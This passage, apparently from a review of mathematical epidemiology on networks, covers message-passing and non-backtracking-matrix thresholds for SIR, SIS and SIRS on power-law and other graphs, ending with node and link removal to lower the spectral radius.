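Let f(τ) be the rate at which a node transmits along a given link at time τ after catching the infection, allowing for the chance that it has already recovered. With time in mean recovery times, f(τ) = λe^(−(1+λ)τ). Each node starts out susceptible with probability z and infected otherwise. Then

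H(i←j; t) = 1 − ∫₀ᵗ f(τ) [1 − z Π H(j←l; t − τ)] dτ,

where the product runs over all neighbours l of j except i. For j to infect i by time t, it must transmit at some time τ after its own infection, and must itself have caught the infection by time t − τ. The expression in square brackets is the probability of the second condition.

The product leaves out i because the equation describes the first infection of i, and until then i is susceptible and cannot have infected j. On a tree, the other neighbours of j are in separate branches, so their messages are independent and their probabilities multiply.

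When the outbreak is over, only the total probability of transmission along a link matters. This is the integral of f,

T = λ/(1 + λ),

and the equation becomes

H(i←j) = 1 − T + Tz Π H(j←l).

A node with one contact has no other neighbours, so its message is 1 − T + Tz. We can compute every message on the tree by starting from these nodes and working inwards. The probability that node i escapes infection is z times the product of all messages arriving at i.

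An infected node that recovers late is more likely to infect all its contacts, so its transmissions are not independent. This does not affect the calculation, because the messages arriving at a node come from different neighbours, each with its own recovery time.

The same equations cover diseases whose transmission and recovery rates are not constant. Karrer and Newman compared two diseases with T = 0.8 on random graphs of 100,000 nodes with an average degree of 3. One had constant rates. In the other, nodes became infectious after a fixed delay and recovered after a fixed time, so cases came in waves. The final outbreak size was the same for both because it depends only on T. The formula T = λ/(1 + λ), however, assumes a constant recovery rate. If every infection lasts exactly one unit of time, T is 1 − e^(−λ).

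### The matrix on directed links

If almost no one is infected at the start, z is close to 1, and the equations have a solution in which every message is 1 and no outbreak occurs. Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová (2014), in *Percolation on sparse networks*, found the threshold by testing whether this solution is stable. Setting H(i←j) = 1 − ε(i←j) for small ε turns the product into a sum:

ε(i←j) = T Σ ε(j←l), summed over all neighbours l of j except i.

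The small numbers ε form a vector with one entry for each direction of each link, so a network with E links has 2E entries. The sum multiplies this vector by the non-backtracking matrix. Its entry for two directed links is 1 if one leads into the other without returning to the node the first came from, and 0 otherwise. If ν is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, repeated multiplication makes the vector grow when Tν is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. The critical transmission probability is therefore

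T = 1/ν,

which corresponds to a transmission rate of λ = 1/(ν − 1).

Karrer and colleagues derived this result for bond percolation, which keeps each link of a network with probability T and discards the rest. The threshold is the T above which the remaining links connect a finite fraction of all nodes. In the same year, Hamilton and Pryadko's *Tight lower bound for percolation threshold on a quasi-regular graph* (2014) derived the same eigenvalue condition for site percolation, which keeps or discards nodes instead of links.

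The matrix can be large. A network of a million nodes with an average degree of 10 has 10 million directed links. A smaller matrix is enough to find ν. Let xᵢ be the sum of ε(i←j) over all neighbours j of i. The eigenvalue equation for a link is νε(i←j) = xⱼ − ε(j←i). Using it once in each direction and adding up over the neighbours of i gives

ν²xᵢ = ν Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ − (kᵢ − 1)xᵢ.

This equation contains only quantities for nodes. It is equivalent to finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with 2N rows and columns, made up of four N-by-N blocks:

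| | First N columns | Last N columns |
|---|---|---|
| First N rows | A | I − D |
| Last N rows | I | 0 |

Here A is the adjacency matrix, D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and I is the identity matrix. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2018), in *Relevance of backtracking paths in epidemic spreading on networks*, used this form for networks of up to 10 million nodes. This form gives the correct ν on a connected network with at least one loop, but on a finite tree it gives 1 instead of 0.

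### Stars, random graphs and dead ends

In a star, a non-backtracking walk can go from one leaf to the hub and on to another leaf, where it has to stop. Because no such walk can go on forever, every eigenvalue of the non-backtracking matrix is 0. The same holds for all finite trees. The adjacency matrix of a star with 400 leaves has a largest eigenvalue of 20, which comes entirely from walks that backtrack. *Centrality metrics and localization in core-periphery networks* (2015) calls this effect reflection, in which the hub raises its neighbours' values and they raise the hub's in turn.

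In a large random graph, ν is close to κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1, the average number of further contacts of a node reached along a link. The critical transmission probability is therefore

T = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

Parshani and colleagues' condition gives the same value for SIR. If every node has k contacts, ν is exactly k − 1.

Hamilton and Pryadko gave an example in which dead ends separate the two eigenvalues. They started with an infinite tree in which every node has d contacts, and attached r extra nodes to each, with no other contacts. An infection that enters one of the extra nodes can go no further, so the percolation threshold remains 1/(d − 1) however large r is. They proved more generally that removing nodes with a single contact, and repeating this until none are left, does not change ν unless the network is a finite tree. The adjacency eigenvalue, by contrast, grows with r:

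Λ₁ = d/2 + √(d²/4 + r).

With d = 3 and r = 100, the true critical probability is 0.5, but 1/Λ₁ is 0.086 and the degree-based formula gives 0.019. The degree-based formula fails because it assumes links join nodes at random, whereas most links here lead to dead ends.

The next table compares this tree with three other networks. The power-law network is the one from Goltsev and colleagues' simulations with a largest degree of 323, and its ν is the estimate ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1.

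| Network | Λ₁ | ν | 1/Λ₁ | Critical T for SIR | Same, as a rate λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with 400 leaves | 20 | 0 | 0.050 | none | none |
| Random graph, every node of degree 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Power law, γ = 4, 100,000 nodes | 18.5 | 13.1 | 0.054 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Tree with 100 dead ends per node | 11.6 | 2 | 0.086 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

### The SIR simulations of 2010

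Prakash et al. presented their eigenvalue result as the first to cover both arbitrary epidemic models and arbitrary networks. If 1/Λ₁ were the threshold for every model, the SIR threshold would also fall to zero for γ above 3. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested this in 2010 on random graphs of three sizes with γ = 4.5. They started each outbreak from one randomly chosen node and recorded how many nodes it had infected by the end.

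For the three network sizes, the eigenvalue theory predicted thresholds of 0.112, 0.080 and 0.057, while the mean-field theory of SIR predicted about 0.31 for all three. In simulations, the threshold did not approach zero as the networks grew, and the mean-field prediction was much more accurate.

A rough calculation for the largest network shows why. A predicted threshold of 0.057 corresponds to a hub with about 310 contacts. At that rate in SIR, the hub is infected only once and infects about 17 of its contacts. Each of them has about three other contacts and causes an average of 0.17 further infections, so the outbreak ends after about 20 cases. In SIS, the 17 infected contacts could together reinfect the hub about once.

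The mean-field value is also inexact, because mean-field theory treats ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) as a rate, whereas message passing shows that it is a probability. A transmission probability of 0.31 corresponds to a rate of about 0.45 if nodes recover at a constant rate, and about 0.37 if every infection lasts equally long. The correction widens the gap between the SIR threshold and 1/Λ₁.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras conjectured that on fixed random networks with γ above 3, the threshold vanishes for every model with a steady state, such as SIS, and stays finite for every model without one, such as SIR.

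For γ up to 3, the SIR threshold also vanishes, because κ grows without limit. At γ = 2.5, with the usual cap on degrees, 1/κ falls as N^(−1/4). Links in these networks lead to hubs so often that an epidemic can spread through them even though each hub is infected at most once. Below γ = 5/2, Λ₁ and ν are nearly equal in large networks, so SIS and SIR have nearly the same threshold. Immunity therefore makes the greatest difference above γ = 3, where the SIS threshold vanishes but the SIR threshold does not.

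### Networks with short loops

The derivation assumes that the branches leading into a node are separate, but loops in real networks can connect them. In a square of four nodes where each link transmits independently with probability 0.5, infection can travel from one corner to the opposite one by two routes, each of which works with probability 0.25. At least one route works with probability of about 0.44, but adding the two probabilities gives 0.5, because the sum double-counts the case in which both routes work.

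Karrer and Newman proved that this error never makes message passing underestimate the probability of infection. They imagined drawing all recovery and transmission times before the outbreak begins. The number of nodes from which infection could reach node i in time is then at most the sum of the numbers that could reach it through each neighbour. *The relationships between message passing, pairwise, Kermack-McKendrick and stochastic SIR epidemic models* (2016) describes the message-passing result as a "worst case scenario" and shows that the well-mixed model of 1927 is a limiting case of message passing.

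On any network that is not a finite tree, 1/ν is therefore a lower bound on the critical transmission probability, and it is at least as tight as the bound 1/Λ₁. It can be well below the true threshold. On an infinite square grid, for example, every node has four contacts, so ν is 3 and the bound is 1/3, but the exact threshold for bond percolation is 1/2.

Loops do not always cause large errors. Karrer and colleagues compared message passing with simulations on two networks with loops, a file-sharing network of 62,586 nodes and a map of the Internet with 22,963. The predicted sizes of the connected clusters agreed closely with the simulated ones. *Assessing Percolation Threshold Based on High-Order Non-Backtracking Matrices* (2016) reports, however, that the estimated threshold is not close enough on many other real networks. One proposed correction excludes triangles from the matrix, but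 this can overestimate the bond percolation threshold, so the result is no longer a safe lower bound.

### Localization on dense groups and overlapping hubs

The non-backtracking matrix was meant to avoid the localization that affects the adjacency matrix. Martin, Zhang and Newman (2014), in *Localization and centrality in networks*, compared the two matrices on eleven real and artificial networks. They found localized adjacency eigenvectors in several networks but no localized non-backtracking eigenvectors in any.

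Later work found that localization can still occur, though not around a single hub. In *Localization of nonbacktracking centrality on dense subgraphs of sparse networks*, Timár, Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2022) analysed a small, fixed group of nodes inside an infinite network. If the group on its own has a larger non-backtracking eigenvalue than the surrounding network, the eigenvector concentrates on the group and its immediate neighbourhood.

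Suppose 20 people who all know one another belong to a large random network with κ = 5. Within the group, each person has 18 contacts besides the one the infection came from, so ν is 18 and 1/ν is about 0.056. The rest of the network has a critical probability of 0.2. At transmission probabilities between these two values, an infection that reaches the group may infect most of its members, but the outbreak soon dies out elsewhere. The group cannot act as a lasting source of infection because its members become immune. The threshold for a large outbreak therefore remains 0.2, and the bound of 0.056 is correct but too low to be of much use.

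Two hubs with many contacts in common have a similar effect. If they share c contacts that have no other links, a walk can go from one hub to the other through a shared contact and return through any of the other c − 1. This gives ν = √(c − 1), close to the adjacency eigenvalue of a star with c leaves. With 101 shared contacts, ν is 10 and the estimated critical probability is 0.1, although an SIR infection can pass through each hub only once.

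In random graphs with γ above 3, such overlaps are rare. At γ = 4 and a million nodes, two hubs with 300 contacts each share about 0.1 contacts on average. Overlaps may be more common in real networks, since two popular websites or two airports often have many of the same links.

Pastor-Satorras and Castellano found a milder form of localization in random power-law graphs. For every γ they examined, the non-backtracking eigenvector was concentrated on a set of nodes that grows with the network but more slowly than N. For γ above 5/2, this set was largely unrelated to the nodes where the adjacency eigenvector is concentrated, and the non-backtracking eigenvector's entries did not depend strongly on degree. The earlier finding of no localization concerned concentration on a few nodes, so the two results are consistent. This milder localization does not invalidate the estimate 1/κ for these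 graphs, but it makes ν a poor guide to where an outbreak will be largest.

### Finite networks

*Percolation on complex networks* (2021) notes that the percolation threshold is defined only for networks whose size goes to infinity. In a finite network, the average outbreak grows smoothly with λ, and the growth becomes steep near 1/ν.

In some finite networks the eigenvalue is misleading even as a rough guide. *Algebraic bounds for heterogeneous site percolation on directed and undirected graphs* (2015) points out that a cluster can contain much of a large finite network even when Tν < 1. In a star, which is an extreme case, ν is 0 and the condition holds for every T, yet an infected hub infects a share T of all the leaves, whatever the size of the star. Karrer and colleagues' statement that a large cluster never occurs on a tree therefore needs a limit on degrees. The eigenvalue correctly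 implies that the outbreak cannot continue for many steps, but two steps are enough to reach every node of a star.

The problem disappears in large random graphs with γ above 3, because even the largest hub is connected to a vanishing share of the network, but it remains in a small organization where one account or server is connected to everything else.

### Using the non-backtracking matrix for SIS

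Karrer and Newman could not find a similar solution for SIS. Shrestha, Scarpino and Moore (2015) proposed an approximate one in *A message-passing approach for recurrent-state epidemic models on networks*, to remove an error in mean-field theory that they called the "echo chamber" effect.

Their example has two linked nodes that never recover. One starts infected with probability 0.01, and the other starts healthy. If the first node also starts healthy, neither is ever infected, so each node's probability of infection should end at 0.01. In mean-field theory, each node's probability raises the other's, and both rise to 1.

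To prevent this, Shrestha and colleagues defined ρ(j→i) as the probability that j is infected and caught the infection from a neighbour other than i. Only this part of j's infection can be passed to i:

dρᵢ/dt = −ρᵢ + λ(1 − ρᵢ) Σⱼ ρ(j→i),

dρ(j→i)/dt = −ρ(j→i) + λ(1 − ρⱼ) Σ ρ(l→j),

where the first sum runs over all neighbours of i and the second over all neighbours of j except i. In the two-node example, this keeps the first node at 0.01, but the second still rises to 1. When infection is rare, the second equation contains the non-backtracking matrix, and the predicted SIS threshold is λ = 1/ν.

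In tests on a karate club of 34 people and several other small networks, these equations usually predicted the probability of infection more accurately than the pair approximation did, except early in an outbreak. Most of the detailed comparisons used rates far above the threshold, such as λ = 2 in the karate club, where 1/Λ₁ is 0.15. In a test closer to the threshold, at λ = 0.185, the infection died out, as predicted by the new equations but not by mean-field theory. This is weak evidence for the new threshold, because mean-field theory underestimates the threshold in most networks and an SIS infection among 34 people can easily die out by chance.

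Shrestha and colleagues defended excluding return infections by arguing that people who catch a disease repeatedly may be catching different strains. They acknowledged that return infections appear to matter for gonorrhoea and ringworm and, citing Chatterjee and Durrett, that allowing return infections has important consequences for thresholds on power-law networks.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras focused on those consequences in their 2018 reply. They first compared Λ₁ and ν on 109 real networks. The two eigenvalues were almost the same except where degrees varied little, and they predicted simulated SIS thresholds about equally well. Because this comparison could not settle the question, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras turned to random power-law graphs.

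| Degree exponent | Comparison with simulated SIS thresholds |
|---|---|
| γ = 2.2 | both predictions very accurate, 1/ν slightly better |
| γ = 2.8 | both predictions fall towards zero, but 1/Λ₁ follows the simulated rate more closely |
| γ = 3.2 | the simulated threshold and 1/Λ₁ keep falling, but 1/ν levels off |

1/ν has a small advantage at γ = 2.2 because it subtracts one contact per node, the neighbor that infected it and is often still infected. This correction fails around a large hub because it omits the hub's reinfection by its many leaves.

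At γ = 3.2, the simulated SIS threshold fell below 1/ν in large networks, so 1/ν is not a lower bound on the SIS threshold, although it is one for SIR. The theorems on power-law graphs imply the same for every γ above 3. According to one passage in the 2018 paper, 1/ν stays finite for any γ above 5/2, but the paper's own formula and its results for γ = 2.8 put the limit at 3.

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also simulated a version of SIS in which, if i infects j and then recovers, j cannot infect i until another neighbour has infected i. On a star where the hub is infected first, the hub can never be reinfected, and the infection soon ends. On random graphs with γ = 3.2, the infection died out at every λ they tried, sooner at higher λ, and after about the same time in networks of different sizes. At very high λ, a node infects all its neighbours almost at once, and none of them can infect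 it again, so it is effectively immune, as in SIR.

This experiment confirms that SIS needs return infections to persist around a hub. It is a weaker test of Shrestha and colleagues' equations, which predict a lasting infection above 1/ν. In the simulated model, j still cannot infect i even after j recovers and catches the infection from someone else, whereas the equations allow j to do so.

The non-backtracking matrix can give a valid result for SIS if the calculation keeps return infections. Masuda, Preciado and Ogura (2019), in *Analysis of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic dynamics in networks via the non-backtracking matrix*, used it to prove a lower bound on how fast SIS infection dies out. On any connected undirected network, their bound is stricter than the one from mean-field theory. Let qᵢⱼ be the probability that i is infected and its neighbour j is susceptible. With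 equal rates on all links, they showed that

dqᵢⱼ/dt ≤ −(1 + λ)qᵢⱼ + P(i and j both infected) + λ Σ qₗᵢ,

where the sum runs over all neighbours l of i except j. The middle term describes j recovering while i is still infected, after which i can infect j again.

Together with the exact equation for ρᵢ, this inequality implies that infection on a star with k leaves dies out exponentially if λ is below 2/(√(2k − 1) − 1). For 400 leaves the limit is 0.073, the same value Mata and Ferreira obtained from their pair approximation. In SIR, j becomes immune when it recovers, so the middle term disappears. The remaining expression contains only the non-backtracking matrix, and setting the growth rate to zero gives the SIR threshold, λ = 1/(ν − 1).

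## Temporary immunity: where SIRS falls between the two

In 2010, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras conjectured that on networks with γ above 3, the threshold vanishes for every model with a steady state. SIRS is a good test because it has a steady state, like SIS, but a hub that has just recovered is immune, as in SIR. Immunity lasts 1/η mean recovery times on average, so at η = 0.2 a node is immune for five times as long as it is infected. The conjecture implies that the SIRS threshold vanishes for every η above 0. Around 2015, physicists concluded from simulations and scaling arguments that the conjecture fails for SIRS, but proofs from 2025 and 2026 show that it holds.

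### The mean-field threshold

Let rᵢ be the probability that node i is immune. Quenched mean-field theory for SIRS then has two equations for each node:

dρᵢ/dt = −ρᵢ + λ(1 − ρᵢ − rᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼρⱼ,

drᵢ/dt = ρᵢ − ηrᵢ.

When infection is rare, immunity is rare too, because rᵢ settles at about ρᵢ/η. Products of these small probabilities are negligible, which leaves the same linear equation as for SIS. The threshold is therefore 1/Λ₁ for every η, as Ferreira, Sander and Pastor-Satorras (2015) note in *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks* and Lorenzoni, Cota and colleagues (2026) note in *Epidemic spreading on multigraphs*. Immunity affects only the level of infection above the threshold. Adding the immunity term to Goltsev and colleagues' calculation divides the infected fraction by 1 + 1/η, which is 6 at η = 0.2.

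This threshold is doubtful because the same linear equation results at η = 0, where immunity is permanent, and the SIR simulations of 2010 contradicted 1/Λ₁. The theory treats the states of neighbours as independent, but a hub is usually immune when many of its contacts are infected, because it has recently infected them. They recover while it is immune, so it may have no infected contacts left when it becomes susceptible again.

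The pair approximation includes part of this effect. With the matrix that Lorenzoni and colleagues give for SIRS, the threshold on a large star with k leaves works out to

λ²k = 2(1 + 1/η).

The right-hand side is 2 for SIS and 12 at η = 0.2, which makes the threshold about 2.4 times as high as for SIS. But for any fixed η above 0, the threshold still falls as 1/√k.

Friedrich, Göbel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analysis of the survival time of the SIRS process via expansion* that if both models start from the same infected nodes, one can match their random events so that every node infected in SIRS is also infected in SIS. With this matching, infection dies out in SIRS no later than in SIS. Since it dies out quickly in SIS below 1/Λ₁, it does so in SIRS too.

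### How long a star stays infected under SIRS

When the hub of a star recovers, about λk of its leaves are infected. After a further time t, a share e^(−t) of them still are, and each has a chance of about λ of reinfecting the hub once it is susceptible. Reinfection is likely only if λ²k·e^(−t) is above 1, so the infection usually ends if the hub stays immune for longer than ln(λ²k). The probability of such a long immunity is

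e^(−η ln(λ²k)) = (λ²k)^(−η).

The hub therefore goes through about (λ²k)^η cycles before the infection dies out. In SIS, by contrast, the lifetime is exponential in λ²k.

Ferreira and colleagues derived the k^η growth with a similar argument and confirmed it in simulations of stars at λ = 0.05. Friedrich and colleagues proved that the mean lifetime is at most (ln k + 2)(4k^η + 1) for every λ. Lam, Nguyen and Yang (2024) showed in *Optimal bound for survival time of the SIRS process on star graphs* that the mean lifetime is within constant factors of (λ²k)^η + ln k when λ is between a constant times 1/√k and 1/2. At higher λ it is of order k^η, and raising λ further makes little difference, because leaves cannot infect an immune hub however fast they transmit.

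The table shows the main term at λ = 0.1, in mean recovery times and without constant factors.

| Hub's contacts | SIS | SIRS, η = 2 | SIRS, η = 1 | SIRS, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^43 | 10,000 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 10^434 | 1 million | 1,000 | 4 |

In the last column, the main term is smaller than ln k, so the infection lasts about as long as the last leaves take to recover.

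Only the hub's immunity matters here. When Lam and colleagues gave immunity only to the hub, so that leaves became susceptible as soon as they recovered, the lifetime had the same order. The immunity also has to be complete. According to *Gradually Declining Immunity Retains the Exponential Duration of Immunity-Free Diffusion* (2025), if protection fades gradually instead of ending all at once, the lifetime on a star is close to that of SIS, even when the average level of protection is the same as in SIRS.

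### Hub-driven and collective transitions

Boguñá and colleagues compared hub lifetime with travel time, and Ferreira and colleagues turned that comparison into a criterion for other models. If the lifetime grows faster than the travel time as the network gets larger, the threshold goes to zero. Otherwise, the threshold is finite, and infection can persist only through ordinary spread across the whole network, which Ferreira and colleagues called collective activation.

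They applied the criterion to SIS, SIRS and models in which well-connected nodes transmit less along each link. These models include the contact process as physicists define it and one in which the transmission rate between nodes of degrees k and k′ is λ/(kk′)^θ.

| Model | Lifetime around a hub of degree k | Prediction for γ above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | exponential in k | hub-driven, zero threshold |
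| Rate λ/(kk′)^θ, θ below 1/2 | exponential in k^(1−2θ) | hub-driven, zero threshold |
| SIRS | k^η | collective, finite threshold |
| Rate λ/(kk′)^θ, θ above 1/2 | does not grow with k | collective, finite threshold |
| Contact process | does not grow with k | collective, finite threshold |

SIRS is the closest case, because for γ above 3 both times grow as powers of N. The lifetime around the largest hub grows as N^(η/(γ−1)). The travel time between two such hubs grows as N raised to the power

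(γ − 3) ln(1 + 1/λ)/((γ − 1) ln κ),

where κ is again the average number of further contacts of a node reached along a link. As λ falls, this power increases without limit, so at small enough λ the infection always dies out around a hub before it reaches another. The lifetime is longer only if

λ > 1/(κ^(η/(γ−3)) − 1).

The two powers give γ − 3, but the paper's formula has γ − 1. At γ = 4 and κ = 5, the limit is 0.04 for η = 2 and 0.25 for η = 1. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that any amount of waning immunity restores a finite threshold for γ above 3. For γ below 3, the travel time does not grow with N, so they expected the threshold to vanish as in SIS.

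Their simulations agreed with this. At γ = 2.2 and 2.7, the threshold fell in line with 1/Λ₁ even when immunity lasted a long time. At γ = 4, it levelled off in large networks for η up to 1, but for higher η it was still falling at the largest sizes they could simulate. They also tested two real networks. In Gowalla, a social network with 196,591 users and γ of about 2.4, the threshold was close to the eigenvalue prediction of 0.0059 for every η. In a network of 334,863 Amazon products, linked if customers bought them together, γ is about 3.5, and longer immunity raised the threshold well above the prediction of 0.042.

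However, a threshold that looks constant in simulations can be misleading. In another simulation from the same paper, with transmission rates divided by (kk′)^0.4 and γ = 3.5, the measured threshold looked constant although the criterion predicts that it vanishes. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the networks, and the same explanation could apply to SIRS.

### Hubs whose contacts are also hubs

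He, Dhara and Mukherjee (2026), in *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power-Law Networks*, proved that the SIRS threshold is zero on random graphs with any γ above 2 and a smallest degree of 3. If every node starts infected, then for every λ, η and δ above zero, the infection survives for at least exp(N^(1−δ)) with probability tending to 1 as N grows. If only one randomly chosen node starts infected, the probability that the infection survives this long does not shrink to zero. Chatterjee, Sivakoff and Wascher (2025), in *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence*, independently proved the same survival time for γ above 3.

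Both proofs rely on a structure that the criterion leaves out, a hub whose contacts include many other hubs. He and colleagues call it a hierarchical star. In their version, a central hub has k contacts, each with k further contacts. Infection around any one smaller hub lasts only for a time that grows as a power of k, but the central hub is repeatedly reinfected, and each time it can restart the infection around smaller hubs where it has died out. The whole structure loses the infection only if it dies out around nearly all the smaller hubs before the central hub can restart it. He and colleagues showed that the infection's lifetime on the whole structure is exponential in a power of k. A large network contains about N^(1−δ) separate structures of this kind, which reinfect one another over longer distances.

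Simulations could hardly have revealed this mechanism. Even in SIS mean-field theory, a star needs at least 100 contacts to sustain an infection at λ = 0.1. By a rough calculation for γ = 4 and a smallest degree of 3, the largest hub in a network of 100 million nodes has about 1,400 contacts, but only about one of them has 100 or more contacts of its own. In a network of a trillion nodes, the largest hub would have about 27 such contacts.

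A further difficulty in the proofs is that an additional infection can shorten a SIRS epidemic, because a node infected earlier may be immune when it would otherwise have passed the infection on. A structure that sustains infection on its own might therefore fail to do so inside a larger network. Chatterjee and Durrett did not have to rule this out in their proof for SIS, where an additional infection can never shorten an epidemic.

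Lam and Nguyen (2026), in *Supercriticality of Epidemics on Random Networks*, got around the problem by giving every node random times at which it recovers if infected and random times at which it loses immunity if immune. If the most recent of these times was for losing immunity, the node cannot be immune, so a transmission that arrives then leaves it infected. They followed only the infection passed on by such transmissions. This reduced process never has more infected nodes than SIRS, and adding infections cannot make it die out sooner.

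For γ between 2 and 3, they proved that the infection survives for a time exponential in N, which meets the stricter standard. For γ above 3, the best proven bound is still exp(N^(1−δ)), and the theorems for that range do not estimate the fraction of nodes infected. Chatterjee and Durrett used duality to estimate this fraction for SIS, but SIRS is not known to have that property.

The 2010 conjecture is therefore correct for SIRS, at least by the looser standard for survival, but it is false if it is meant to cover every model with a steady state. Chatterjee and colleagues also studied a model in which each healthy contact of an infected node isolates that node at rate α. On any network, the infection dies out within a time of order N if λ is below α. On power-law graphs with γ above 3 and a smallest degree of 3, it lasts exponentially long if λ is high enough, so the threshold is positive.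 A hub has no advantage in this model because its many healthy contacts isolate it almost as soon as it is infected. When infected nodes instead isolate themselves at a fixed rate, the threshold is zero, as in SIRS.

### Hubs in direct contact

For γ below 3, the largest hubs are often in direct contact, and a much simpler structure is enough. Göbel, Klodt and Krejca (2026), in *Reemergence of the Epidemic Threshold in SIRS Infections on Connected Stars*, considered about (ln N)² linked hubs, each with its own ℓ leaves, where ℓ grows as a power of N. Infection dies out around a given hub at a rate of roughly (λ²ℓ)^(−η), and an active neighbouring hub restarts it at a rate of order λ. Restarting is faster if λ is above about

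ℓ^(−η/(1+2η)),

apart from logarithmic factors and an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. The infection then lasts for at least a time of order N^(ln N). A fixed number of hubs cannot achieve this, because sooner or later they are all immune for long enough at the same time.

When immunity is very short, the exponent of ℓ is close to −1/2, as in SIS. It is −1/3 at η = 1 and −1/7 at η = 0.2. With longer immunity, this upper bound on the threshold therefore falls more slowly as ℓ grows. Friedrich and colleagues had proved another upper bound, N^(−(3−γ)/2), for hyperbolic random graphs, a model that places nodes in a curved space and links those that are close together. This bound comes from a densely linked core and does not depend on η. Göbel and colleagues showed that the core gives the lower of the two upper bounds when γ is below 2 + 1/√(1 + 2η), which is 2.58 at η = 1 and 2.85 at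 η = 0.2. As immunity lengthens, the core gives the best known bound over a wider range of γ.

Friedrich and colleagues also studied networks in which every node has close to d contacts, where d grows with N, and links are spread so evenly that no group of nodes is cut off from the rest. On these networks, the SIRS threshold is close to 1/d for any fixed η. As mean-field theory predicts, waning does not affect the threshold here, because an infected node always has plenty of susceptible contacts.

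Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the role of hubs by allowing repeated links between the same two nodes, which strengthens the connections between hubs. In SIS at γ = 2.4, the threshold fell as N^(−0.42) with repeated links and as N^(−0.34) without them. In SIRS with η = 0.2 and γ = 2.6, repeated links did not significantly affect how the threshold or the infected fraction changed with N. They found the same for the contact process and concluded that SIRS resembles it because infection does not last long around a single hub.

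The different values of γ weaken this comparison, because at γ = 2.6 repeated links had only a small effect on SIS too. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the earlier criterion, which classed SIRS as hub-driven for every γ below 3. Whichever is right, the threshold can vanish in this range. Lam and Nguyen's proof uses direct links between high-degree nodes and does not need infection to last long around any one of them.

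### How slow waning must be

On very large power-law networks, hubs keep the threshold at zero for any fixed positive η, however long temporary immunity lasts. For γ above 3, the threshold becomes positive only when immunity is permanent. The theorems keep η fixed while N grows, so they do not apply if immunity lasts longer in larger networks.

In networks too small to contain hierarchical stars, the comparison of lifetime and travel time is more useful. Ordinary spread without reinfection starts at a λ of about 1/(κ − 1). For γ above 3, the inequality derived from Ferreira and colleagues' formulas gives a lower value only if

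η > γ − 3.

By this estimate, distant hubs lower the threshold at γ = 4 only if immunity is shorter on average than the infection. At γ = 3.5, they can lower it even if immunity lasts up to twice as long as the infection. The estimate ignores constant factors, but it fits the simulations at γ = 4, where the threshold levelled off for η up to 1.

Less is known about networks without large hubs. For any random graph with a giant connected component, Lam and Nguyen proved that the infection survives for a time exponential in N when λ and η are both above some constant that depends on the degrees. When immunity wanes more slowly, it is not known whether the infection survives even on an infinite line of nodes. For very small η, Lam and Nguyen could not rule out that it dies out at some arbitrarily high values of λ.

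## What each view implies for immunizing a network

Immunizing a node, by vaccinating a person or disconnecting a machine, removes it from the contact network. If only some nodes can be immunized, the best choice depends on what determines the threshold. In heterogeneous mean-field theory, the best nodes to immunize are those with the most contacts, because the threshold, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, depends on squared degrees. In quenched mean-field theory, they are the nodes whose removal lowers Λ₁ the most. But if the principal eigenvector is localized, these nodes may all lie in one small part of the network. For SIR, the relevant eigenvalue is that of the non-backtracking matrix.

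### The case for lowering Λ₁

Lowering Λ₁ helps even where 1/Λ₁ is not the true threshold. Since 1/Λ₁ is a proven lower bound on the threshold for SIS, SIRS and SIR, a smaller Λ₁ widens the range of λ in which infection is certain to die out quickly.

Lowering Λ₁ also tightens Ganesh and colleagues' upper bound on the mean survival time of SIS. For a network of 100,000 nodes with Λ₁ = 18.5, the bound at λ = 0.05 is about 170 mean recovery times. If removals lower Λ₁ to 15.3, the bound falls to about 53. At λ = 0.06, the bound doesn't apply to the original network, but it is about 150 for the reduced one.

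In *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius To Control Epidemic Spread*, Saha, Adiga and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for the minimum-cost set of links or nodes whose removal brings Λ₁ below 1/λ. Others fix the number of removals and look for those that reduce Λ₁ the most.

### Removing one link or one node

Let fᵢ again be the entry of the principal eigenvector at node i, with the squares of all entries summing to 1. Then Λ₁ equals the sum of 2fᵢfⱼ over all links. Deleting the link between i and j removes 2fᵢfⱼ from this sum, which gives the first-order estimate of the fall in Λ₁. The eigenvector then adjusts to the remaining links, and this adjustment can offset only part of the loss. Λ₁ therefore falls by at most 2fᵢfⱼ, and by at least the same product calculated from the new eigenvector, as Van Mieghem, Stevanović and colleagues (2011) showed in *Decreasing the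 spectral radius of a graph by link removals*.

In the five-node star, the leading eigenvector's entry is 0.71 for the hub and 0.35 for each leaf, so the estimated drop in the largest eigenvalue from deleting one link is 0.5. The actual drop is 0.27, from 2 to √3. The estimate is too high because the leaf's entry depended entirely on the deleted link.

Removing node i deletes all its links, whose terms add up to 2Λ₁fᵢ². The node's own entry also disappears, so the remaining entries have to be rescaled to make their squares sum to 1 again. With this correction, the estimated fall is

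Λ₁fᵢ²/(1 − fᵢ²),

which is close to Λ₁fᵢ² when fᵢ is small. Restrepo, Ott and Hunt, in *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links*, derived both forms and recommended the simpler one for large networks. The simpler form fails for the hub of a star, where fᵢ² is 1/2. It predicts that Λ₁ falls by half, whereas the full formula correctly gives a fall to zero.

Restrepo and colleagues then removed nodes one at a time from a yeast protein network, a map of the Internet and a university email network, recalculating the scores after each removal. In all three, choosing nodes by this estimate lowered Λ₁ much more than choosing them by degree. In the email network, where links have a direction, some nodes with few contacts mattered far more than some of the best-connected ones.

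### Why the best set is hard to find

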